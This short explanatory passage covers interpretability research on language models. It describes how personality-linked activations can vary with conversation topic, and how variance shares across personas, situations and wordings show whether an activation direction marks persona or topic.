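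A model's activations can vary with topic even within one area of personality. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) found that the activations of neurons linked to personality formed a cluster for each of four topics, with some overlap. The researchers used a method designed to separate labelled groups, which makes the clusters look more distinct than they are. Even so, a change of topic could be mistaken for a change of persona.

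An assessor can measure this confusion by treating the projection as another score in the crossed layout of personas, situations and wordings. Suppose persona accounts for 60% of the variance in projections onto one direction and situation for 10%, while the shares are reversed for another direction. The first direction is then a reasonable marker of persona for that set of personas and situations, and the second mostly tracks what the conversation is about.
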